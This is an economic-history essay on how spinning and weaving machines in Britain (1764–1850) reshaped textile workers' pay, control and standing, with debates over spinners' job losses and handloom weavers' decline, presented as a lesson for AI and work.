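# Textile Mechanisation and AI: What the Industrial Revolution Shows About Whose Work Is Valued

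## Making cloth by hand before 1770 and how its workers were ranked

Between about 1764 and 1850, machines took over the spinning and weaving of cloth in Britain, and most of the work moved from cottages to factories. Cotton was mechanised first, and wool and linen followed some way behind. Historians treat the change as the leading example of the Industrial Revolution, Britain's shift from hand production to powered machinery. Mechanisation changed which textile workers earned well and how much control they had over their work.

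Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) return to this period because many of them expect AI to put people out of work, and the handloom weaver is a stock example of a worker replaced by a machine, as the economic historians Humphries and Schneider note in *Stranded spinsters* (2018). In *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Johnson use the period to warn that output per worker can rise for decades while workers' wages do not.

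### From fibre to finished cloth

Cloth-making has four stages. Workers clean and straighten the fibre, spin it into yarn, weave the yarn into cloth, and finish the cloth for sale.

In Lancashire, the centre of the cotton trade, women and children did the early stages of the work. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, describes how they laid the raw cotton on a tight hammock of cords and beat it with willow switches. For fine yarn they also washed it. George Crompton, whose father Samuel invented one of the spinning machines, remembered his mother tucking up his petticoats and setting him to tread cotton in a tub of soapsuds in the 1780s, soon after he could walk. After this preparation, the worker carded the cotton by drawing it between two brushes set with wire bristles until the fibres lay straight.

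The spinner then pulled and twisted the fibre into thread on a wheel. The common cotton wheels made only one thread at a time, and the spinner had to stop to wind on each length, so this was the slow stage. In 1736 a House of Commons committee heard that one weaver needed four spinners to keep him supplied (Daniels, 1920, *The Early English Cotton Industry*). Weavers of wool and linen needed yarn too, and Humphries and Schneider estimate that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 spinners by 1750 even if all had worked full time, which made hand spinning the largest manufacturing job in the country. Spinners lived in nearly every part of Britain, and the vast majority were women and children.

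Weaving was more often a man's job, though many women also wove. The weaver stretched the lengthways threads, the warp, on a loom and passed a shuttle carrying the crossways thread, the weft, from one hand to the other. Much Lancashire "cotton" had a linen warp, from Ireland or Germany, and a cotton weft. In 1733 John Kay patented a flying shuttle, which the weaver could jerk across with one hand, but for about thirty years few cotton weavers used it.

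Cloth came off the loom dull and unfinished, and was known as "grey" cloth. The merchant bought it and sent it out for finishing, usually to specialists: dyers, bleachers who whitened it, calenderers who pressed it smooth, and shearers who trimmed its surface. Woollen cloth needed more finishing than cotton. Fullers pounded it in water to thicken it, and shearmen cut the raised surface level with heavy hand shears. Wool also had its own preparatory trade, combing. Workers carded short wool much as they did cotton, but wool combers first had to comb the long wool used for worsted, a smooth and hard-wearing cloth.

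### Putting-out and the piece rate

Most of these people worked at home on materials that belonged to somebody else. Under this arrangement, which historians call putting-out, a merchant or manufacturer supplied fibre or yarn and paid the worker for the finished piece. Many Lancashire weavers had earlier bought their own yarn and cotton and sold the cloth at market. Chapman traces their move to putting-out, in the early eighteenth century, partly to the warping mill, a frame for laying out warp threads. The mill was too bulky and too seldom used to be worth buying for a single weaver, so merchants prepared the warps and handed them out.

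Cotton employers were slower to hand out ready-spun weft. Some tried it and gave up, because nobody could detect bad spinning until the whole piece was woven. They found it safer to give the weaver raw cotton and hold him responsible for all the work, including the spinning. In the wool trade, employers more often dealt with spinners directly. Thomas Griggs, a clothier on the border of Essex and Suffolk, had about 400 people spinning for him in 22 parishes.

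In British money, there were twelve pence (written d) to the shilling (s). Under putting-out, a clothier such as Griggs gave a woman wool that he still owned and paid her about 7d for each pound she returned as yarn. This was a piece rate, a payment per unit made, so her weekly earnings depended on her output as well as the rate. At 7d a pound, a woman who spun two and a half pounds in a week earned 17½d, and one who spun four pounds earned 28d.

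A real wage is money pay divided by the price of what workers buy. *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, by Humphries and Schneider, puts spinners' average pay in the 1760s at 3.19d a day and the price of a single adult's daily goods at 3.31d, so a spinner's real wage was slightly less than one day's goods. The labour share is the part of an industry's income that goes to workers instead of owners. Allen's *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2016) gives an average price of 279d for a standard piece of cotton cloth in 1800–14, of which 189d went on yarn. If the weaver had received, say, 60d of the remaining 90d, the labour share at the weaving stage would have been two-thirds.

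Employers could cut piece-rate pay in more than one way. Griggs's books listed a rate of around 10d a pound when he was paying about 7d, because he applied a discount that varied with the state of trade. Suffolk yarn makers met once a year to agree on what they would all pay. Employers could also cut weavers' pay by lengthening the piece without raising its price. When weavers of checks (patterned cloth) around Manchester stopped work in 1758, one of their main demands was a standard piece of eighty yards, with pay in proportion for any other length.

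### Four measures of rank

A labour value hierarchy ranks kinds of work, here by pay, control over the work, social standing, and difficulty of entry. A trade can rank high on one measure and low on another. The most convenient source on pay is Arthur Young, a writer on farming who toured southern England in the summer of 1767 and asked about wages wherever he found a cloth industry. Extracts from his account of the tour appear as *Arthur Young on the Southern Woollen Industries, 1768*.

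| Work | Weekly pay, 1760s | Control over the work | Social standing | Difficulty of entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand spinner | About 1s 7d on average; at most 3s for a girl at Sudbury | Own hours at home; no say over the rate | Low; parishes gave spinning to paupers | Low, though fine yarn took skill |
| Plain weaver | 7s to 9s at Sudbury | Own pace at home; merchant owned the yarn | Middling, and higher for those with land or their own cloth to sell | Low |
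| Wool comber | 12s to 14s at Sudbury | Hand tools and own pace; clothier owned the wool | Higher; a distinct trade | Higher; the law asked for an apprenticeship |
| Cloth finisher | Probably above plain weavers; Young gave no figure | High for masters with their own premises, less for their men | Higher; a distinct trade | High; a long apprenticeship in law |
| Building labourer | About a weaver's pay in Manchester | Little; a day wage under a master's eye | Low | Very low |

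Young recorded the pay for several jobs in one place, the Suffolk wool town of Sudbury, so they can be compared. Combing was "the best of all their employments", and a comber there earned more than four times what a strong girl of fifteen or sixteen could make by spinning. His figures need some discounting, because outsiders tended to record what a hard-working woman could earn in a good week. Humphries and Schneider collected more than 2,500 observations of spinners' pay and found that wages in account books were about a third lower than those outside observers reported, after allowing for the year, the fibre and the kind of worker.

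How low spinners ranked is a matter of dispute. Allen has used a figure of 12d a day for the early 1770s, which would have put a spinner level with a man hired for casual day work, who averaged 11½d in the 1760s. Humphries and Schneider found a single observation to support it, again from Young, on a tour of the north. Their own average for the 1760s rests on only 26 observations, which is thin, but for the 1750s they have 703, mostly from East Anglia, and the average there is 3.68d. In a later reply to Allen, Humphries and Schneider report that a larger set of wages gave the same result: spinners earned little even beside other women workers. On this evidence spinning belongs at the bottom of the pay ranking. (The quarrel has a second half, over whether spinners' wages explain the invention of the spinning machines.)

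Home workers fared better in control over their work. A spinner could leave her wheel for the harvest and return to it in winter, and the yarn master could do little to watch her. This led to a long dispute over measurement, because some spinners wound their yarn into hanks shorter than the set length. The textile historian John Styles traces attempts to stop this "false reeling" to at least two centuries before the Worsted Acts of the late eighteenth century. Weavers had similar freedom. Allen, reconstructing the week of a good male weaver, assumes that he took Sunday and Monday off, worked nine and a half hours on each of the other five days, and spent about a third of that time setting up the loom and mending broken threads. This freedom was worth less where pay was low. At Witney, the Oxfordshire blanket town, Young found weavers working from four in the morning to eight at night, by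 candlelight in winter.

Daniels thought popular histories had exaggerated the cottage worker's independence. The merchant already owned the materials and paid a wage for working on them, so in his view the factory changed the economic relation between employer and worker very little. He was right about ownership, but he gave little weight to the cottage worker's freedom to choose when to start and stop, which made working for a merchant different from working in a factory.

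Workers' standing is harder to measure than their pay, and the best evidence is indirect. Parish officers set paupers to spin, charity schools taught spinning to poor children, and in 1765 a prisoner in Chelmsford complained that his keepers made him spin for 4d a day. The use of spinning as poor relief and punishment suggests that it had little prestige. Daniels tallied the textile trades in the first Manchester directory, published in 1772. The tally includes dyers, calenderers, shearers and two woolcombers, as well as 78 bleachers in the surrounding villages. Apart from some silk weavers, it has one weaver and no spinners. Because a directory lists people in business, it is only a rough guide to respect, but it does separate those who traded in their own names from those who worked for somebody else.

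Some weavers also farmed. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer who grew up in Mellor, near Stockport, recalled that in 1770 only six or seven of Mellor's fifty or sixty farmers paid their rent entirely from the land; the rest relied partly on spinning or weaving. Chapman took this as typical of early Lancashire. Daniels checked Radcliffe's account against other records, including the 1801 census, and concluded that people who combined farming with textile work were a fairly small part of the industry, as were weavers in business for themselves. Daniels's view is better tested, and it suggests that the ordinary weaver near Manchester was a wage worker with a loom at home.

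### How skilled was a weaver?

Weaving plain cloth by hand was easy to learn and took very little money to start. Acemoglu and Johnson describe handloom weaving this way, though a few pages earlier they call the weavers who later lost their work to the power loom skilled artisans. Chapman says coarse cotton weaving took no special skill and people picked it up quickly. Young noticed the same in wool: at Witney a boy of fourteen earned as much as a grown man because "the work is of that nature". At Sudbury girls of seven or eight wove ships' flags for 2s 6d or 3s a week, about as much as a girl twice their age could make by spinning.

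Weavers' pay also suggests that their work was not hard to learn. Allen, drawing on Young's visit to Manchester in 1768, finds that a weaver there earned about as much as a building labourer, and employers should have had to pay more for a skill that was hard to learn. The handloom weavers' famously high earnings came later, once machines had made yarn cheap and weavers scarce.

The weavers knew their trade was easy to enter and tried to restrict entry. In 1756 the Manchester smallware weavers, who made tapes and other narrow goods, limited master weavers to three apprentices each, barred journeymen from taking any, and set the term at seven years. In 1758 the check weavers also asked for a seven-year term. Their proposal would have recognised everyone already in the trade, which would have been necessary only if many of them had never served that term. They also wanted the trade brought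 under the apprenticeship law of 1563, which required seven years' service in the crafts that existed when Parliament passed it.

The courts did not help the weavers. In spring 1759, eighteen check weavers were tried at the Lancaster assizes for combining to demand 2s above the usual price for an eighty-yard piece, and the court fined them a shilling each. The judge, Lord Mansfield, told them that Manchester owed its prosperity to people's freedom to set up in a trade, and that Parliament might do well to repeal the apprenticeship clauses. Chapman found that the weavers' clubs were seldom strong enough to enforce such rules on their own.

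Cloth finishers had a more secure position. Fulling, dyeing and shearing woollen cloth were old crafts by 1563, so the seven-year apprenticeship rule covered them. The rule also formally covered wool weaving, but by 1770 how closely employers followed it varied from trade to trade. The nature of the work also strengthened the finishers' position, because a shearman could spoil cloth that already contained everyone else's labour with one slip of the blades.

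Some weaving was difficult and took time to learn. Cloth with woven figures needed a more complicated loom and a boy to help raise and lower the warp threads. The loom cost so much that the employers who supplied the yarn often lent weavers the money for it.

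## Spinning machines and the loss of home work for women, 1764–1834

Spinning was the slow stage of cloth-making, and the shortage of yarn grew worse when cotton weavers began using the faster flying shuttle in the 1760s. The economic historian Joyce Burnette writes that it could take as many as ten spinners to supply one weaver, while the House of Commons had heard a figure of four in 1736. Between about 1764 and 1780, three Lancashire men built machines that spun many threads at once. Cotton was the easiest fibre to spin by machine, so its spinning was mechanised first. Wool and flax followed, and by the 1830s hardly anyone in Britain earned a living at a spinning wheel.

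### The jenny, the water frame and the mule

A spinner at a cotton wheel held a roving, a loose rope of carded fibre, in one hand and drew it out while turning the wheel with the other to twist it. James Hargreaves, a weaver from near Blackburn, copied these movements in the jenny, which he built in about 1764. It had a row of spindles, eight at first, and a sliding bar that gripped one roving for each. The spinner turned a single wheel to drive all the spindles, pulled the bar back to draw out all the threads at once, and pushed it forward to wind them on. A woman could work a small jenny by hand in her own cottage, though its yarn was too soft for anything but weft.

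The water frame, which Richard Arkwright patented in 1769, drew out the fibre evenly, the part of spinning that took practice. The roving passed between pairs of rollers, each pair turning faster than the one before, so that the cotton stretched thinner as it went through. A spindle then twisted and wound the thread without stopping. The worker who minded the frame joined broken threads and changed full bobbins, which a child could learn to do. Arkwright's yarn was strong enough for warps, but his machines needed a horse or a waterwheel to drive them, and so a mill to house them.

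Chapman wrote that the jenny "simply multiplied human hands", whereas the water frame replaced human skill. Spinners also cared about who owned the machines. They told a parliamentary committee, which reported in 1780, that "the Jennyes are in the Hands of the Poor" and the patent machines mostly in the hands of the rich (quoted in Acemoglu and Johnson). This soon changed, because jennies were cheap and needed no water or steam, so employers could also buy them and have the spinning done on their own premises under supervision. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, treats that move out of the cottage as the most important social step in the mechanisation of cloth.

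Samuel Crompton's mule, of about 1780, combined the two earlier machines. Rollers fed out the roving, and a carriage holding the spindles rolled away from them, stretching and twisting the threads, then rolled back while the yarn wound on. The mule could spin very fine thread, and it moved spinning from women to men. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* (2024) traces this change through the business records of Samuel Oldknow, an early manufacturer of fine cottons, for 1788 to 1792, when spinners still worked mules by hand. Oldknow's men earned more than his women, apparently because strength helped in working the larger mules, which more easily made the finest yarn, and that yarn had the highest piece rates. The records show no clear sign that he paid women less for the same yarn. Men had therefore begun to take over mule spinning before mules moved into factories.

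Acemoglu and Johnson give the labour needed to spin 100 lb of cotton as over 50,000 hours by hand, 2,000 with Crompton's mule in 1780, 1,000 with a 100-spindle mule in about 1790, and 300 by about 1795, when water or steam partly powered the mules. Humphries and Schneider estimate that a full-time hand spinner made about two and a half pounds of cotton yarn a week, which at twelve hours a day, six days a week, is about 2,900 hours for 100 lb. Allen thinks a good spinner made a pound a day, which would mean 1,200 hours. The 50,000 hours can only be for very fine thread, which Indian spinners were famous for and British spinners seldom attempted, so the figure doesn't show how many Suffolk or Lancashire women one mule replaced. Even so, a mule in 1795 probably took fewer hours to spin fine thread than a hand spinner took to spin coarse thread.

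Women who found work in spinning mills earned more. In *Stranded spinsters*, Humphries and Schneider estimate that factory pay in the 1790s was about twice what hand spinners had averaged over the century. But mill workers could no longer choose their hours or pace, and they often worked in unhealthy rooms. The mills also employed far fewer people than hand spinning had.

### How much work disappeared

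Benjamin Schneider, the junior partner in that research, later estimated that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, were spinning by hand around 1770, and that machines did away with nearly all of this work within a few decades. He calls the result the largest case yet examined of technological unemployment, meaning work that is lost to a new technique and not replaced by other jobs. He published the study in *Past & Present* in 2026 and summarises it in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*.

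The figure of 700,000 is cautious. Nobody counted spinners, so historians estimate their number from how much fibre Britain used and how much one spinner could process. The slower they assume spinners worked, the higher the estimate. The historian Craig Muldrew estimated that over a million women and children were spinning by 1750. Schneider's earlier calculation, which Humphries and Schneider cite, gave between 1.18 and 1.38 million for the 1770s. If either is nearer the truth, the loss was larger than Schneider now says.

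Measuring what happened to these people is harder, because Britain had no unemployment statistics. Schneider read more than 200 written sources for reports of whether women had work, what kind it was, and why it had disappeared. An earlier version of the study, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), drew on more than 2,200 separate observations. Three surveys matter most.

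Arthur Young made the first of three surveys of women's work around 1770, on three tours of England and through his correspondents. Women could find work almost everywhere, and Young or his informants reported spinning in more than half of the places they described. Frederick Eden, who wrote on the condition of the poor, published the second survey in 1797 and found only a handful of places where women's work was scarce or seasonal. The third came from a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, which sent out a questionnaire in 1832 and published the answers in 1834. Of the 1,563 parishes that replied, 14% had no work for women, 34% had little or irregular work, and 19%, including some of the same parishes, had seasonal work.

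These surveys covered different places, so Schneider also compared only the locations that appear in both Young's account and the later replies to the commission. Around 1770, women had work in all of them, and it was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40% of the locations had spinning. By the early 1830s, none reported any spinning, half reported only scarce or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth reported that women's work was seasonal.

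Eden's survey fits this account least well. Schneider dates the first harm to the 1780s, yet in the 1790s Eden found women at work nearly everywhere. Eden described fewer places than Young, which may explain some of the discrepancy, but the uneven spread of the machines probably explains more. *The Industrial Revolution* collects local reports from the early 1790s. In two Devon towns, Barnstaple and Ottery St Mary, jennies had made the spinners uneasy but had not yet affected trade. At Pucklechurch in Gloucestershire, the weaker spinners had already lost their work. The rest had to spin finer thread, and because a pound of finer thread is longer, they did more work for the same money. For wool, most of the collapse in employment seems to have come after 1797.

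Schneider also compares the old work with the new. Spinning had employed 8% of the population, nearly all of them women and children. In the 1851 census, the factory jobs that the new machines had directly created employed less than 1% of the population. Men and boys held more than half of those jobs, which left women and girls with less than 0.5%. About 7.5% of the population would therefore have needed other work.

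A headcount gives a similar result. Britain had about 21 million people in 1851, so 1% of the population was 210,000, of whom at most 105,000 were female, compared with some 700,000 spinners eighty years before. This comparison measures how far the work had shrunk, but it can't trace what became of the people who had done it, since most of the women of 1770 were dead by 1851. Schneider accepts that some of the former spinners must have found work outside the textile mills.

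He cannot say how many women were out of work in any year, or for how long, because the replies to the commission describe places, and a parish that answered "little work" might have had five idle women or fifty. Most spinners pieced together a living from several jobs, so the damage shows up as a mixture of no work and too little. Humphries and Schneider note that farmers in the corn-growing counties were hiring fewer people in the same decades, so women there would have lost some work even if nobody had invented the jenny. The best evidence that machines were to blame is that a number of parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked.

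### Whether other work took the spinners in

Many historians have thought that the spinners fared well enough. J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who were critics of the mill owners, observed in 1919 that workers stopped attacking spinning machines after the riots of 1779. They explained that any labour the machines displaced was "soon absorbed by an expansion of trade", and that weaving had room for the rest. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the passage and largely agree with it. The explanation has some truth to it, since cheap yarn set off a boom in handloom weaving and some former spinners learned to weave.

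However, by Acemoglu and Johnson's own count, Britain had 108,000 handloom weavers of cotton in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820. Even if all 132,000 additional weavers had been women who used to spin, weaving would have taken in fewer than one in five of Schneider's 700,000. Adding all 115,000 people who worked in cotton-spinning factories in 1820, men included, raises the share to just over a third. These figures exclude wool and linen, and any weavers who joined before 1788, so the real share could have been higher, but almost two-thirds of the 700,000 remain unaccounted for.

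Many of the new jobs also went to men. Men worked the larger mules, and Humphries and Schneider describe the extra weaving as mainly work for male weavers in the northern textile districts. Women wove too, but a new loom in the house was often a husband's or a son's. *Observations on the Loss of Woollen Spinning* (about 1794, reprinted in part by Fordham University) describes the same split in the wool trade. The combers were men and boys, who might find other work, while a labourer's wife and daughters in a country parish with no manufacturing had only occasional field work. The pamphlet calls it "a mockery of misery" to tell such a woman to set her children to work where there was no wool.

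Distance also kept women from mill work. People had spun in almost every part of Britain, but the mills opened first along fast rivers in places like the Peak District and later in the steam-powered towns of the North. A farm worker's wife in Essex could take a job in a Lancashire mill only if her whole family moved, and mill owners wanted women and children and had few jobs for men. Early mill owners had so much trouble finding workers that many took pauper apprentices, orphans whom parishes sent away to work, while women in other parts of the country were idle.

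Women had spun in the months when farms did not need them, so harvest work could not replace spinning. This is probably why some parishes in the 1830s called women's work seasonal, since the summer farm work remained after the spinning had gone.

The claim that displaced spinners were absorbed into other work fairly describes parts of Lancashire in the 1780s, where the riots had taken place, but not the wool-spinning villages of the South and East. The end of rioting is weak evidence that spinners in those villages found other work, because women who spun alone at home in Suffolk had no nearby mill to attack.

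Spinners' earnings had been small, but they had helped keep labourers' families off parish relief and had let some unmarried women live without a husband's wage. Humphries and Schneider argue that when this work disappeared, wives became dependent on their husbands' wages before those wages were high enough to support a family, and many families fell back on parish relief. On this account, many wives had no paid work to give up, whereas historians have usually explained the male-breadwinner family as the result of wives choosing to leave paid work for the sake of home comfort or their children's schooling. Schneider also suggests that the end of spinning is an important reason why women's paid employment in Britain stayed below its pre-industrial level until the 1980s, though he presents this long chain of cause and effect as likely rather than proved.

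### Did high wages bring the machines?

Historians also disagree about why anyone mechanised spinning. Allen argues that British labour was expensive compared with machines and fuel, so a labour-saving machine would pay for itself in Britain but not in France or India. In an earlier article he used the same argument to explain the timing. In his series, spinners' daily earnings rose from 8d in 1750 to 12d in the early 1770s, just as the machines were appearing.

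Humphries and Schneider used their low wage figures to challenge this argument. Most of their spinners earned 3d or 4d a day, and earnings did not peak before the jenny. Allen (2018), in *Spinning their Wheels*, replied that these were the earnings of women who spun part-time. He had already assumed that a good full-time spinner made a pound of yarn and earned 8d a day, and that a typical spinner worked 40% of full time. Forty per cent of 8d is 3.2d, so his model predicted earnings close to those they had found. He also objected that many of their output records came from spinning schools and charity schemes, where one would expect spinners to be slow.

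His more basic point is that cheap labour makes a labour-saving machine a worse purchase. A machine that halved the labour in a pound of yarn would save 4d where spinning cost 8d a pound, but only 2d where it cost 4d, and the price of the machine would be the same in both places. The reasoning is sound, and it applies well to the jenny because women worked it and the labour it saved was also women's. An employer could not use it to replace expensive men with cheap women, as he later could with the power loom.

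Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, replied that the hours a spinner took hardly matter. Merchants paid by the pound, so a pound of yarn cost them 8d whether it took one day to spin or two. If expensive labour had prompted the inventions, the piece rate should have risen first, but their 2,187 observations of piece rates show no boom around 1760. They also noticed that Allen had dropped the 12d figure from his new chart. Without it, his series is flat from 1750 to 1779 and no longer explains why three inventions came so close together.

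The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same footnote. Richard Guest's 1823 history of the cotton trade put the cost of spinning a pound of weft in 1760 at 9d. Allen divided this by the daily value of a woman servant's yearly wage, 8.275d, and got 1.09 days of work per pound, close to his estimate of a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider pointed out that Guest had also said it took three adults to prepare and spin 12 lb of weft in the fourteen days the weaver needed to weave it. If half of that labour was spinning, one and a half spinners made 12 lb in fourteen days, or 0.57 lb each per day. Their calculation is more direct because it does not rely on a wage from another occupation. Neither calculation is strong evidence, because Guest was writing some sixty years later and nobody knows where he got his figures.

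Demand for yarn grew for decades without pushing up spinners' pay. Humphries and Schneider argue that merchants sought spinners further afield instead of paying more. John Hart, a sailcloth maker in Warrington, had about 8,000 spinners in and around the town in 1756 and thirty people handing out flax elsewhere. Other manufacturers imported yarn from Ireland. Humphries and Schneider also argue that the merchants were few enough to hold rates down together. Allen doubts this and points to Witney, where 60 to 80 blanket makers needed spinners from the surrounding villages and so, he thinks, had to compete for them. But those makers had belonged to a single chartered company since 1711, and it had helped them resist wage claims by their journeymen.

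On the timing, Humphries and Schneider have the better case, because piece rates, which are what employers paid, did not rise. The comparison between countries is still open. It depends on what spinners earned elsewhere, and Humphries and Schneider object that Allen's French figures rely on the same sort of travellers' reports that misled him about Britain. Their own explanation, which they rightly call speculative, is that inventors wanted more yarn per worker, more even yarn, and a way to make use of cheap, underemployed women and children.

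The loss was large whichever side is right. Allen agrees that spinners earned very little, calls their loss of work the first example of mass technological unemployment, and counts the end of hand spinning as a major cause of rural poverty in the late eighteenth century.

### Why economists left the spinners out

Historians of women's work have long written about the hand spinners, but economists mostly have not. This neglect began early. The Hammonds noted that many economists of the time saw labour move smoothly from spinning into weaving and concluded that machinery would be painless everywhere, but these economists were looking at the cotton districts.

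Sparse records are a large part of why historians paid little attention to the loss of women's spinning work. Few spinners had a single employer or a formal occupation, so they left far fewer records than men did, and a historian could easily mistake the end of their work for a minor episode. A wife who lost her spinning also did not look unemployed to outsiders, because she was at home. Schneider adds that quantitative economic historians had no existing data series to work with and probably did not think to build one from written descriptions, although these were plentiful.

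Parish after parish in the spinning districts told the Poor Law commission that women could not get work. This makes it hard to believe that women there left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, as some scholars have argued about women during the Industrial Revolution.

Küsters and Schneider (2025) found that economics textbooks leave out technological unemployment when they explain what technology does to jobs, even though the economists whose writing the study examined broadly agreed that it can happen.

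## The rise and collapse of the handloom weavers, 1780–1850

The spinning machines took work from women across Britain, but for a generation they made cotton weavers better off. Mills produced far more yarn than hand spinners had, and nobody yet had a machine that could weave it cheaply, so merchants needed more handloom weavers. In 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as factory workers. By 1820 they earned less, and by 1850 their trade had nearly disappeared. The power loom, a water- or steam-driven machine, took their place, but most of the fall in their pay came before there were many power looms.

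### Cheap yarn and scarce weavers

Cotton handloom weavers did not exist as a body before the 1770s and had effectively vanished by the late 1840s, according to Duncan Bythell's *The labour force* (2011), a chapter of a book he first published in 1969. All-cotton cloth became practical only with the strong warp yarn from Arkwright's water frame, and it was illegal until Arkwright obtained an Act of Parliament in 1774. Britain imported 6.9 million lb of raw cotton in 1780 and, by Acemoglu and Johnson's figures, 26 million lb a year in the early 1790s. Cotton goods rose from 6% of British exports in the mid-1780s to 42% thirty years later.

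Weaving all this yarn took more people. Allen estimates that the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 95,000 in 1792 and 184,000 in 1806. William Radcliffe, a manufacturer from Mellor, described the rush in an 1828 memoir, which Modern History Sourcebook reprints in part. His neighbours repaired lumber-rooms, old barns and cart-houses, broke windows through their blank walls and filled the spaces with looms.

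The merchant bought the yarn and sold the cloth, so a weaver's pay had to come out of the difference. Allen writes this as a formula:

weekly income = (price of a piece − cost of its yarn − manufacturer's other costs and income) × pieces woven in a week

He applies it to printer's cloth, a standard medium-grade cotton woven in pieces 29 yards long. A good weaver threw the shuttle about 100 times a minute while the loom was running, but stoppages reduced his average over the day to 65 picks (passes of the shuttle) a minute. At that rate he finished about 2.1 pieces in a week of 47½ working hours. At Allen's average prices for 1800–14, each piece sold for 90d more than its yarn cost. The weaver therefore earned less than about 190d a week (90d × 2.1), because the manufacturer's costs also came out of that sum.

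Because yarn made up two-thirds of the price of a piece of cloth, a small change in that price made a large difference to the weaver's income. In a 2017 revision of the paper, Allen put the average price at 300d a piece instead of 279d, for a slightly longer period. The extra 21d a piece would have added 44d to the weaver's weekly income. His estimates of weavers' pay are therefore no more reliable than the price series they are based on, though the general pattern agrees with what contemporaries reported.

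On his calculations, weavers of printer's cloth earned about as much as building labourers in the late 1780s and early 1790s, then much more than them for about twenty years from the late 1790s. In the revision he estimates that weavers earned 93% more between 1793 and 1817 than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a labourer's. Economists call such a premium a rent, meaning pay above what is normally needed to get somebody to do the job. Weavers had moved up the pay ranking because there were too few of them, not because plain weaving had become harder to learn. People picked up the work quickly, so the shortage was unlikely to last.

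### A loom that was slower than a weaver

Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman with little knowledge of machinery, started work on a power loom after dining with some Manchester men while on holiday in 1784. He had heard of automatons that could play music or chess, and thought that if a machine could do that, one could surely weave. The chess player later turned out to be a fraud. His first loom needed two men to work it. He hired skilled mechanics, patented improved versions, and built a mill of 20 looms, first powered by a bull. In 1790 others leased his design and built a mill for 400 looms, but it burnt down. By then Cartwright had spent about £30,000, and he never produced a profitable loom. Parliament gave him £10,000 in 1809 because others had infringed his patents.

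William Horrocks of Stockport got further. He began experimenting in 1795, had about 50 looms running by 1800, and soon afterwards patented a loom that used a crank to drive its moving parts. Thomas Johnson, also of Stockport, developed the dressing machine, which he and his employer, William Radcliffe, patented in 1803 and 1804. Weavers had to stiffen the warp threads with flour paste to keep them from breaking, and handloom weavers repeatedly stopped work to do it. Johnson's machine treated the whole warp beforehand, which allowed one weaver with an assistant to mind two power looms.

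Horrocks's loom averaged only 35 picks a minute, about half the speed of a good handloom weaver. It could compete because mill owners ran it for twelve to fourteen hours a day and hired women, whom they paid less. Over six twelve-hour days, one woman and her assistant running two looms would have made about 1.6 times as much cloth as a man working 47½ hours at home. A power-loom weaver earned about 11s a week in 1818, while a handloom weaver had earned 20s in 1806.

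Later improvements mostly made the looms faster. Richard Roberts's patent of 1822 brought the average to about 76 picks a minute. By 1836 the best looms ran at 100, and by 1860 at 200.

### Whether high pay brought the power loom

Allen argues that the weavers' boom is the reason anybody could make money from a loom as slow as Horrocks's. The dearer hand weaving was, the worse a machine could be and still undercut it. To test this he takes a mill with 100 looms and works out the annual return on building it at different loom speeds, using average prices and wages for 1800–14. The return is the value of r that satisfies

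K = Σ (pq − costs) / (1 + r)^t, summed over years t = 1 to 10

where K is the cost of building the mill, p the price of a piece of cloth, and q the number of pieces the mill makes in a year. Faster looms raise q in proportion. They use more yarn too, but the wages of the weavers and mechanics stay much the same, so each piece costs less.

Manufacturers expected a return of 10% to 15%. With a dressing machine, the mill returned 15% at 38 picks a minute and 10% at 36. Horrocks's loom ran at 35 picks a minute when it went into commercial use. Without a dressing machine, a loom of that speed would not have covered its running costs.

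Allen then considers what would have happened without the boom, if weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage. Cloth would have sold for 249d a piece instead of 279d, and a power loom would have needed about 64 picks a minute to be worth installing, or about 80 without the dressing machine. No loom reached 64 until about 1822. On this account, the machine that replaced the weavers became worth installing nearly twenty years earlier because they had prospered. Allen also says that without the boom the power loom might never have been invented, since few people would have paid for so many years of development with no income from it.

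Allen's 2017 revision keeps the argument but changes the numbers. He now thinks that a Manchester weaver in 1768 earned only about 70% of a labourer's wage, so he uses that ratio to estimate what weavers would have earned without a boom. The power loom then breaks even at a speed of 33 picks a minute with the boom and about 70 without it.

The model's 33 or 38 is close to the actual 35, but this tests only one machine, which was a marginal success. Horrocks's firm stayed in business until 1814, but few others followed, and Britain had only 2,400 power looms in 1813. High pay also fits the spread of the loom better than its invention. Cartwright spent his £30,000 between 1784 and about 1790, and Horrocks started in 1795, but on Allen's own figures the pay of printer's-cloth weavers did not surge until the late 1790s. (Weavers of coarser cloth had done well around 1780, which may have been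 enough to interest Cartwright.) Cartwright's persistence also counts against the idea that nobody would have paid to develop an unprofitable loom, because he did. The boom probably kept a slow loom in use while mechanics improved it.

Allen's other evidence comes from Ulster, in the north of Ireland, where a large linen industry still wove by hand in the 1840s. By then power looms had taken over nearly all cotton weaving in Britain, and they needed only small changes to weave linen. Ulster had the same laws and access to the same machinery, so Allen attributes the difference to low Irish wages. After a great many people died or emigrated during the Famine of the late 1840s, wages rose in the 1850s and power looms arrived. A writer on the flax trade explained in 1862 that as long as a man would work a handloom for a shilling a day, no power loom could do the job much more cheaply.

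This supports the claim that wages affect whether employers buy a machine, but less strongly than it appears to. A shilling a day is 72d for a six-day week. English cotton handloom weavers averaged only slightly more in 1830, at 75d a week, and power looms still replaced them. The properties of linen must also have mattered. Linen yarn stretches less than cotton, and Allen cites the historian K. James, who found that power looms spread slowly in Ulster even after the Famine because manufacturers still had technical problems to solve.

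### How far pay fell

The standard figures on weavers' pay come from the statistician George Henry Wood, who in 1910 assembled what records he could find of cotton industry wages. Acemoglu and Johnson reproduce his series. Handloom weavers averaged 240d a week in 1806, 99d in 1820 and 75d in 1830. Factory spinners and weavers averaged 121d in 1806 and 124d in 1820.

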